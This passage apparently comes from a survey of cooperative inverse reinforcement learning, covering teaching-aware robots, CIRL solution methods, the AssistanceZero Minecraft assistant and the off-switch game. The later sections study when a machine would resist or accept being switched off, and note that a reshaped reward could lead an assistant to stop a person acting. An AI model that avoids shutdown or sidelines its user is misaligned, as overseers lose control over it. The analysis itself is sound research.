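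In a further experiment with 58 participants, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe, worth 0 points, or dangerous, worth −2, which gives eight possible reward functions. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available and went back and forth between them. Those showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only doing it.

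Ho and colleagues then fed the demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm that doesn't account for teaching. It recovered the true reward better from people who were showing than from people who were doing. This fits the prediction that users will depart from expert behaviour and that an ordinary IRL learner will benefit. However, detours over safe tiles carried no penalty in this task, and the two groups scored about the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much reward people would give up to teach, which is the trade-off in the paperclip game.

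### Interpreting someone who is teaching

If people choose their actions partly to inform the machine, the machine can learn more by taking this into account. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a simple example. A robot knows it may walk on the pavement, but not whether it may walk on the grass. An expert who is allowed on the grass doesn't care which she uses, so she takes the pavement half the time. A teacher who is allowed on the grass always walks on it, to show the robot that this is allowed.

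Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is an expert, the probability that the grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. A robot that assumes an expert is usually called "literal", and one that assumes a teacher is called "pragmatic". "Pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose one remark over another.

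This reasoning is circular. The human's best choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on how the human chooses. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a pair of rules that are consistent with each other:

P(a^H | s, b, a^R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a^H | s, b, a^R, θ) × b(θ)

The first rule describes the noisily rational human from earlier, except that her action value Q now depends on the robot's belief b, because Q includes the reward the robot will earn after updating that belief to b′. She therefore prefers informative actions exactly to the extent that a better-informed robot will be more useful to her. In the model of Ho and colleagues, the teacher instead values the learner's understanding for its own sake. Fisac and colleagues also assume that people can see what the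 robot is starting to do before they act, which is why a^R appears in both rules.

One test of the method used a simulated kitchen in which a person wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot initially believes she wants salad, which does. On her second turn she waits. The pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, since someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach. The literal robot sees the same actions but doesn't reach this conclusion, because it assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe.

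With four recipes and no initial preference among them, the pairs finished the right meal with these probabilities:

| Human's reliability | Expert human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

At β = 5 the change more than doubles the success rate, but it makes little difference when the human is very erratic. The comparison changes both players at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The simulated humans also follow exactly the model that the pragmatic robot assumes.

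There can be more than one consistent pair, as with the worker's mug. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on whichever convention stands out, but they leave open how a robot should predict which one that is.

### What one action can reveal

The 2/3 in the pavement example is an instance of a general limit on literal robots. Lazarski and Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* derives it for games in which the human acts and the robot then responds. Suppose an expert with the true goal has k equally good actions, and that each of them is also among the m best actions for a rival goal. If the robot gives the true goal a probability of b beforehand, then one such action can raise it to at most

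mb / (mb + k(1 − b)),

however rational the robot assumes the human to be.

In one block-building task, two blocks are already in place, and a person and a robot will each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

An expert who wants A must place her block at the side, so k is 1. An expert who wants B can place hers in either position, so m is 2. The limit is then 2b/(1 + b). If the robot starts by giving A a probability of 0.2, a block at the side can raise it only to 0.4/1.2, or 1/3. The robot still gives B the higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3, a person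 who wants A has no way to get it. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that its user cannot redirect it, whether or not she can switch it off.

Pragmatic reasoning removes this limit. Lazarski and Fisac build it up in four levels:

| Level | Who | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Human | As an expert working alone |
| R1 | Robot | Assumes H0, and usually picks the response it expects to be best |
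| H2 | Human | Anticipates how R1 will respond to each of her actions |
| R3 | Robot | Assumes H2, and picks the response it expects to be best |

The important step is from R1 to H2. R1 chooses with some noise, so anything that makes it more confident also makes it a little more reliable. With an initial probability of 0.2 for A and a moderate amount of noise (β = 1 for the robot), the average rewards that H2 expects are:

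| H2 places her block | If she wants A | If she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

An expert who wanted B was indifferent between the top and the side. H2 prefers the top because a block there rules out A, which makes R1 more likely to respond correctly. People who want B now avoid the side, so a block there can only mean that the human wants A. If the human is perfectly rational, R3 is certain of this and places its own block at the side.

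The conclusion depends on small differences in value. If R1 made no mistakes, it would build B whatever the human did, and H2 would have no reason to prefer either position. If H2 is only noisily rational, a block at the side is weaker evidence. Using the values in the table, that block raises the probability R3 assigns to A from 0.2 to 0.95 at β = 10, to 0.71 at β = 5, and to 0.31 at β = 1, which is no better than the literal robot's limit.

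Lazarski and Fisac prove that stopping at R3 gives an optimal pair of policies under two conditions. First, H2's best actions for each goal must differ from those for every other goal, so that one action identifies the goal. Second, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward with these actions as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The result holds in the limit where both players are perfectly rational.

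The block task meets both conditions, but the paperclip game meets neither. It has infinitely many values of θ and only three actions to signal them with, and at θ = 0.49 the better signal reduces the person's immediate reward by 0.02. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work the case where actions only narrow down the goal. Their tests, like those of Fisac and colleagues, involve no human participants.

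### When the robot misjudges the human

A pragmatic robot learns more from each action, so it also makes worse mistakes if its user isn't teaching. In the pavement example, someone who is allowed on the grass but doesn't care which route they take may happen to take the pavement. The pragmatic robot then rules out the truth, while the literal robot still gives it a probability of 1/3 and can recover later.

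Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game with a shared reward. They rank the four possible pairs from best to worst:

1. pedagogic human, pragmatic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. expert human, literal robot
4. expert human, pragmatic robot

A pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so that pair earns at least as much as a pedagogic human with a literal robot. With a literal robot, a pedagogic human does at least as well as an expert, because she is trying to teach that kind of robot. The literal robot is the best response to an expert, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't help. Treating a teacher as an expert is therefore never worse than treating an expert as a teacher.

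The block task shows the ranking in numbers. With an initial probability of 0.2 for A, perfectly rational humans and experts who toss a coin when indifferent, the average rewards work out as follows:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The choice of which robot to build depends on how many users teach, not only on the ranking. In this task, the pragmatic robot performs better on average if more than half of users teach.

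Milli and Dragan tested this with coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from people. The robot starts with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, watches a demonstration and picks the most likely reward function. The literal robot assumes the demonstrator is a noisily rational expert. The pragmatic robot assumes the demonstrator also values increasing a literal robot's belief in the true reward. Its model uses settings that earlier research had fitted to human demonstrations.

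As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching. This difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that the literal robot is better at learning from teachers. But the pragmatic robot lost the clear advantage it has with simulated teachers.

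Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the supposed teachers were behaving like experts. The expert model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those demonstrating it. When the researchers simulated a population in which 70% followed the pedagogic model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed.

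They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles from one action to the next. An even mixture fitted the whole group best, and the pragmatic robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who mixed the styles evenly. When they let the mixture vary between people as it did in the data, accuracy again fell to 90%. That would still have beaten the literal robot, so mixed behaviour explains only part of the result. People must also depart from the pedagogic model in ways that nobody has identified, and the literal robot handles these departures better.

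Giving the pragmatic robot the mixture model didn't help either, even though that model predicts people's behaviour much better. Milli and Dragan point out that predicting behaviour and inferring preferences are different tasks. Suppose a robot's model of coffee drinkers and tea drinkers is quite wrong about how fast they both walk. The robot could still infer correctly which drink a person prefers from the cup they pick up. Correcting the walking speed wouldn't improve this inference, and would make it worse if the correction also distorted how the robot interprets the choice of cup.

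In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac reply to this criticism that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, however accurate its model of them is. They argue that a literal robot tends to be overconfident in its first guess.

Milli and Dragan ask how well a robot does with people as they actually behave, while Lazarski and Fisac, in their reply, ask what a person could achieve if she knew how to use the robot. In the block task, when the robot's initial probability for A is 0.2, someone who wants A can't get it from a literal robot, but someone who knows the convention can get either shape from a pragmatic one. Someone who wants B and doesn't know the convention will place her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then spoil her shape. Which of these effects matters more depends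 on how easily users can learn the convention, and neither paper measures that. When the initial probability for A is above 1/3, both robots respond to the human in the same way, so the choice between them makes no difference in this task.

The participants who were showing the task believed that another person would watch them, so the results may not carry over to people who know they are teaching a machine.

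Good teaching also requires the human to know what the machine already believes. In a CIRL game she can work this out, but a real teacher may have missed some of the machine's lessons. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies a learner with several teachers who don't see each other's lessons. Each lesson is a pair of demonstrations, with the better one marked. In their simulations, a learner whose teacher knows exactly what it believes needs about half as many rounds as a learner that chooses its own questions. This advantage shrinks when four teachers take turns, because they waste lessons on what the learner already knows.

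Mirenzi and Admoni propose that the learner tell the teacher something about its current belief. The learner can summarise the belief, or it can model what the teacher wrongly assumes about that belief and correct it (the "ToM-2", or second-order theory of mind, of the title). They tested both approaches with 101 people who alternated with a simulated second teacher. The learner's final estimate was closer to the true reward with corrections than with a summary or no statement. But when they counted only the improvement from the participants' own lessons, corrections did better than no statement but not better than a summary.

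## Computing good joint behaviour

The paperclip and block-building games are small enough to solve by hand. In larger games, the designer of an assistive machine faces three problems that are easy to confuse. The computation problem is to find a pair of policies that earns as much reward as possible. The coordination problem is to get two separate players to settle on the same pair. The third problem is to make the machine respond well to real people, who don't behave like the humans in these models.

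### An imagined coordinator

A CIRL game is a kind of decentralised POMDP, in which several players share a reward but each sees only part of the situation. Finding the best policies for such problems is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. This is partly because a player's best action depends on what the others may have seen, and the possibilities multiply with every step.

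Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that CIRL games are easier to solve because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. They use a 2013 technique by Nayyar and colleagues that replaces the two players with one imagined coordinator, who sees what both players see, but not θ. In each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for her θ.

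In the mug example, the coordinator can choose from four rules. The worker can always leave the mug, always move it, leave it for coffee and move it for tea, or do the reverse.

The coordinator is a single decision-maker that cannot see θ, so it faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state consists of the world state and θ, so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values. A game with 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ has 1,000 hidden states, however long it lasts. If each player also made a private yes-or-no observation at every step, the hidden state would have to include those observations, and each player would have about a million possible histories after 20 steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can match the reward of any pair of policies in the original game, so solving the POMDP gives the best pair.

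The coordinator and the robot have the same belief about θ, because both know which rule the human received and both see what she does. A mug on the left shows for certain that she wants coffee if the rule is "leave for coffee, move for tea", but the probability stays at 1/2 if the rule is "always leave". Future rewards depend only on the current state, θ and what the players do next, so the rest of the history doesn't matter once the belief is up to date. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief, and the human uses only those and θ.

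The human also needs to consider the robot's belief. Suppose the worker wants the same drink on two mornings, and someone puts the mug back on the left overnight. If she wants tea, she should move the mug only on the first morning, because the robot then knows what she wants. The pair averages 1.95 over the two mornings. If her policy could depend only on θ and the mug's position, her best option would be to move it both times, and the average would be 1.90. *AssistanceZero* cites the 2016 result for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and θ, but the result is weaker than that.

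The reduction keeps the number of hidden states small, but the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 5 human actions and 10 parameters, the coordinator has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, rules to choose from in each step. If the robot also has 5 actions, there are about 49 million combinations. Osa and colleagues describe the POMDP as a theoretical tool and a basis for practical methods, because exact solutions are hard to obtain.

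Using a coordinator also assumes that the human and the robot have already agreed on how to act, but a real person has not agreed to follow the coordinator's rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the computed policies could still help train people as teachers.

### The modified Bellman update

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to avoid searching through the human's rules. It starts from value iteration, a standard method that works backwards from the end of a task. Each backward step, called a Bellman update, calculates the value of acting now from the values already calculated for the next time step.

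For a POMDP, the method evaluates conditional plans. A conditional plan σ consists of an action to take now and a further plan v for each possible observation. A robot cook might plan to add meat, then add bread if the person adds bread and tomatoes if she adds tomatoes. For each plan, the method stores a list α_σ of the plan's value in every hidden state. The plan's value to the robot is the average of this list, weighted by the probability of each state under the robot's belief.

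In a CIRL game, the human takes the robot's reactions into account, so her behaviour changes with the robot's plan. The algorithm therefore cannot treat her as part of the environment, as it could if she followed a fixed policy.

Malik and colleagues noticed that the algorithm already has the information it needs to predict her. When it evaluates a plan, it knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions. She knows both the world state and θ, so the algorithm can work out what each action is worth to her without averaging over a belief. With s standing for the world state and θ together, the update goes as follows:

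1. Take a robot plan σ, with current action a^R and a follow-up plan v(a^H) for each human action.
2. For every s, calculate the value of each human action: Q_H(s, a^H, σ) = Σ T(s′|s, a^H, a^R) α_v(a^H)(s′), where the sum runs over next states.
3. Assume that she takes the best one, and store α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max Q_H(s, a^H, σ).
4. Discard plans that are not the best under any belief, then go back one step and repeat.

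At the start of the task, the robot picks the plan with the highest value under the prior.

In the example with 5 human actions and 10 parameters, the algorithm evaluates a plan in one world state by computing 50 action values, five for each parameter, instead of comparing 9.8 million rules. This works because, once the robot's plan is fixed, the best action for a tea drinker doesn't depend on what a coffee drinker would have done. Malik and colleagues prove that the update still finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory for each step of value iteration by a factor equal to the number of rules.

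For the one-morning mug game, the calculation looks like this:

| Robot's plan | If she wants coffee | If she wants tea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left: coffee. Right: tea | Leaves the mug: 1.0 | Moves the mug: 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Left: tea. Right: coffee | Moves the mug: 0.9 | Leaves the mug: 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Always coffee | Leaves the mug: 1.0 | Leaves the mug: 0 | 0.50 |
| Always tea | Leaves the mug: 0 | Leaves the mug: 1.0 | 0.50 |

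The two best plans are equally good, and the algorithm gives no basis for choosing between them. The robot can still follow one while the worker follows the other, so computing the plans faster does not help them coordinate.

The update does make room for people who choose imperfectly. Instead of taking the maximum in the third step, the algorithm can average over her actions, with probabilities that depend on their values:

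α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(a^H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a^H, σ).

The noisily rational human from earlier is one example. If she has β = 1 in the mug game, either of the two best plans averages 0.68 instead of 0.95. Fisac and colleagues' method for pragmatic robots already allowed this kind of noise, but it divided beliefs into a grid and did not guarantee optimality. The new update works with any model in which the human's choices depend on Q_H. It still assumes that the human anticipates the robot's plan, since Q_H includes the robot's future responses.

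### Experiments in a simulated kitchen

Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game. In each step the person and the robot can each add one ingredient or do nothing, and they earn 1 if they complete the recipe she wants. With two ingredients, exact value iteration took the following times:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
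| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Both exact methods scaled much worse with the number of ingredients than with the number of recipes. This makes sense because each new ingredient adds a possible human action, and every robot plan needs a branch for that action.

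For larger games, they adapted two approximate methods. One, POMCP, samples possible futures instead of evaluating every plan. Their version keeps a running estimate of each human action's value under each θ. With four ingredients and four recipes, it reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP and 0.51 for a variant designed for teams. The results varied a lot between runs. With six or seven ingredients, only the adapted method solved the game. One of the games had about 10 billion states.

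Malik and colleagues also paired different simulated humans with different robots. Humans who followed the CIRL solution got the right recipe 94% of the time if they were perfectly rational and 91% if they were noisy. Humans who acted as if alone got it 70% of the time if rational and 41% if noisy. The robot's training made much less difference. Robots trained on CIRL averaged 77% across all the humans, while a robot trained on IRL with a rational human averaged 76%. The IRL robot succeeded every time with a rational human who taught. These results are stronger evidence for the value of human teaching than for training the robot to expect it.

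Malik and colleagues then ran a pilot study with 12 people, which they describe as very preliminary. Each participant cooked with a virtual CIRL robot and a virtual IRL robot. The CIRL robot succeeded more often overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was significant with five possible recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL robot. However, participants knew that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that didn't, which may have influenced their ratings. Ten participants had technical backgrounds. Each task lasted only two steps because longer ones were too hard to solve exactly.

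### A game with 10^400 goals

The modified update was an early advance, but it still has to calculate values for every possible θ. This was feasible for six recipes and would be infeasible for most things people want help with. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Eli Bronstein and colleagues take on a game with about 10^400 possible goals. They fix a model of the human and look for the assistant's best response to it, rather than searching for the best pair of policies. This problem is again a POMDP of the kind Fern and colleagues had studied. The coordination problem disappears because the assistant adapts to whatever conventions the human model follows.

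Their game is set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. An assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see, but the assistant can see what the person builds. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten block types (counting air), and each player has over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes the building further from it. The jobs range from those that require little knowledge of the plan, such as digging the foundation, to those that require a lot, such as adding decorations.

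Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without planning ahead. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. It received rewards for the person's actions as well as its own, which made it hard to tell which of its actions helped. Early in training, it learned most clearly that the blocks it placed were usually wrong.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and encouraging it to place correct blocks helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that changing the reward this way could be dangerous, because the assistant could gain reward by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. The shared reward is the same whoever places a block.

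The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the person's next action and, for every cell of the grid, the probability that the finished house has each type of block there.

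To choose an action, the assistant simulates many continuations. In each one it picks an action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, samples a response from the predicted human actions, and works out the resulting building. It estimates the reward by averaging over its predictions about the house. If a block has a 70% chance of being right, for example, the expected reward for placing it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When a continuation reaches a situation that the search hasn't visited, the network estimates the remaining reward, and the algorithm updates the values of the actions that led there. During training, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the rewards, the human's actions and the true plans.

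With a simulated human who imitates real players, the results on new houses were:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did just as well without the search, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game. Memory was essential, though. In a separate test, a version without the network layers that carry information from earlier steps made no useful contribution to the house. This is expected in a POMDP, where the assistant needs the history to form a belief.

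### Which human to train with

An assistant that responds perfectly to a model of a person may still respond badly to the real person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, including these four. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
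| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models build far too fast and predict people badly, even though the PPO version is approximately a Boltzmann human. Pure imitation predicts individual actions best, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. The last model uses imitation to propose actions and search to favour those that earn reward, and it comes close to people in both building speed and individual actions. Assistants trained with models of this kind also worked best with the other simulated humans. The imitation models learned from only 18 recorded episodes by five people. They predicted better when they could remember earlier steps, although the formal model assumes the human's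 actions depend only on the current state and the goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two that resemble common ways of training AI assistants. The first learned to predict what a human builder would do next, and acted when it was confident. The second was a copy of the first, trained further to imitate an expert human assistant. Working with the simulated human, neither assistant built more than 3% of the house, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and saved the human about 65 actions. The comparison is limited because the second assistant had only nine recorded episodes of expert help to learn from, whereas AssistanceZero could practise in a simulator that supplied the reward and the true plan. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because a rater would find it difficult to judge whether moving left was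 more helpful than moving up.

Finally, 16 people each built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's help than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others like them. This is good evidence that a best response to a realistic model can help real people, at least where a program can score every block and designers have a large collection of typical goals.

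Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chatbot conversations in the same way, with messages as actions and the user's task as θ. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) studies games of this type, in which the assistant doesn't know the user's intent. It also fixes a model of the user and treats the rest as a POMDP. In its tests, the assistant's model of the user differs from the program that plays the user, which is more realistic than giving the assistant an exact copy.

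### Learning to coordinate

Best responses to a fixed human do not explain how two players who both adapt could arrive at a good pair of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this in the repeated game described earlier, where the preference θ can change every round. They measure success by assistance regret, with the best fixed pair chosen in hindsight:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of rules) − (total reward earned).

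Their guarantee of about 63% means that this regret becomes negligible per round for α = 1 − 1/e.

Computing good joint behaviour is difficult even if one planner controls both players. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5^15, or about 30 billion, pairs of rules. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify this, as the modified Bellman update does, by using the fact that the human's best rule follows from the assistant's. An assistant's rule works like a menu with one response for each human action, and the human chooses the entry that best suits her preference. The planner therefore only has to choose the menu. A new entry adds less value if the existing entries already satisfy most preferences. This property of diminishing returns, called submodularity, makes good approximations possible.

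To see why 63% is the limit, suppose the worker can put her mug in one of five places and the robot can bring one of 100 snacks, each of which satisfies some of her moods. The robot can respond to five mug positions with at most five different snacks, so the best pair of rules uses the five that together satisfy the most moods. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard.

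In this example, a planner can reach that fraction by repeatedly adding the snack that satisfies the most remaining moods. At any stage, adding all five optimal snacks would close the gap to the best coverage, so at least one of them would close a fifth of it or more. After five choices, at most (4/5)^5, or about 33%, of the gap remains. With more mug positions, this bound approaches 1/e, or about 37%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more general method that also works when the human's actions affect the reward. Their hardness result also relies on the connection to coverage, because an efficient learner with low regret for a larger α could solve hard coverage problems.

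Without the planner, the human and the assistant face a coordination problem. To solve it, the human privately runs the planner's algorithm, which recommends a menu and a rule for her, and she follows the rule. The assistant doesn't know the menu. It learns by trial and error, separately for each mug position, which snack has recently earned the most reward. It needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it has seen.

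The assistant has to adapt every time the human's algorithm switches to a new menu. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the pair's regret is at most the planner's regret, plus the assistant's regret from adapting, plus a small term for chance variation. They therefore design the human's algorithm to switch only about √T times in T rounds. The assistant's regret over p stretches of stable behaviour is about √(Tp), which is about T^(3/4) when p is near √T.

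If the players agree on a codebook beforehand, the human can encode each new menu as a sequence of actions. The assistant then needs no trial and error, and the regret falls to about √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Whether two players can achieve this rate without a codebook is an open question.

Both rates hold only if the preferences don't react to the players. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the assistant has to name one of three preferences and the human has only two signals. If the players randomise independently, an adversary who knows how they choose can always pick a preference that the assistant will identify at most half the time. The best fixed pair of strategies would have been right in at least two-thirds of the rounds. The players therefore fall short of that pair's full reward (α = 1) by at least one-sixth of a point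 per round, however long they practise.

The repeated game leaves out world states that carry over from one round to the next, so it cannot represent that the milk is gone because the robot used it up the day before, or that a house is half built. The assistant also has to see the reward after each round to learn the menu by trial and error. The guarantees don't extend to people who invent their own signals as they go.

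## Deferring to a human whose reward is unknown

An assistant that misjudges what a person wants can do harm before it learns better, so people need a way to stop it. Most goals give a machine a reason to avoid being stopped because, as Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small CIRL game to show when a machine has a reason to keep its off switch working. The machine must be unsure of the human's reward and treat her use of the switch as evidence about that reward.

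### The off-switch game

Suppose an office robot plans to cancel a worker's afternoon meetings so that she can finish a report. The plan is worth U to her, where U may be positive or negative. She knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

| The robot's choice | She would let it go ahead | She would switch it off |
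|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the payoff in the table. A rational worker lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative, so waiting earns max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, and the same must be true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The difference between them is the robot's incentive to wait:

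Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

Compared with waiting, the robot loses the first quantity on average if it switches itself off, and the second if it acts at once. Both are positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign.

For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the worker allows the good outcome and prevents the bad one. Even if the robot were 99% sure the plan was good, waiting would still be worth more than acting (9.9 versus 9.8). The reasoning is the same as for the robot that asked which drink to fetch, except that here the worker answers by deciding whether to switch the robot off.

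The robot also has to believe that the worker's decision depends on U. If it thought the worker would switch it off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the worker makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

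This is more than the 2 from acting only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot believes the plan is good with probability p, where p is at least 1/2, waiting is better than acting whenever e is below 1 − p. So when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

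A constant error rate is a crude model, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also study the noisily rational human from earlier. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

π(U) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, and π′ is how steeply this probability rises with U. A correction means that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on U, and it is larger when the robot is less certain. The second term is the loss her corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the assumptions of a normal distribution and this particular kind of noise, and proves that the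 robot's choice always depends only on five summary statistics.

These calculations assume that waiting does not reduce the worker's reward. If an interruption reduces it by 1, waiting is still worth 5 in the first example, but the robot that was 99% sure would now act. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse how the players' best strategies change when sending messages lowers payoffs in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*.

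Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants may strengthen its incentive to defer, but it also makes the robot less useful, since it will interrupt people about obviously good plans or fail to recognise which plans are worth proposing. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot earned the most reward when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced the reward more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

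### Learning and acting in one policy

The robot in the off-switch game waits because it expects to learn something. A system that first learns a reward function and then maximises it can't reason this way in the second stage, because its estimate of the reward is fixed by then. Shah, Freire and colleagues argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that a machine should use a single policy for both learning and acting. Garber, Subramani and colleagues say in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that this allows useful behaviour such as teaching and active learning to emerge.

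Boiling a kettle is an example of how this can help. The worker is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and she will be in a meeting for the next three minutes. Boiling water takes three minutes and making either drink takes one more. The drink is worth 1, and each minute of delay reduces its value by 10%.

| What the robot does | When she gets a drink | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the drink and starts at once | 4 minutes | 0.33 |
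| Waits to learn her preference, then starts | 7 minutes | 0.48 |
| Boils the water, asks her, then makes the drink | 4 minutes | 0.66 |

The third robot does the steps that both drinks share and leaves the rest until it can ask. To choose this plan, it must anticipate getting an answer later. A robot that separates learning from acting would either delay starting the kettle or commit to a drink too early.

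In principle, optimizing a single policy for both learning and acting can never do worse than learning first and then acting, because that is one of the policies available. But it takes more computation, because the machine has to plan over its own future beliefs, as in the POMDPs described earlier. A crude solution to this harder problem might get less reward than a good solution to the simpler one.

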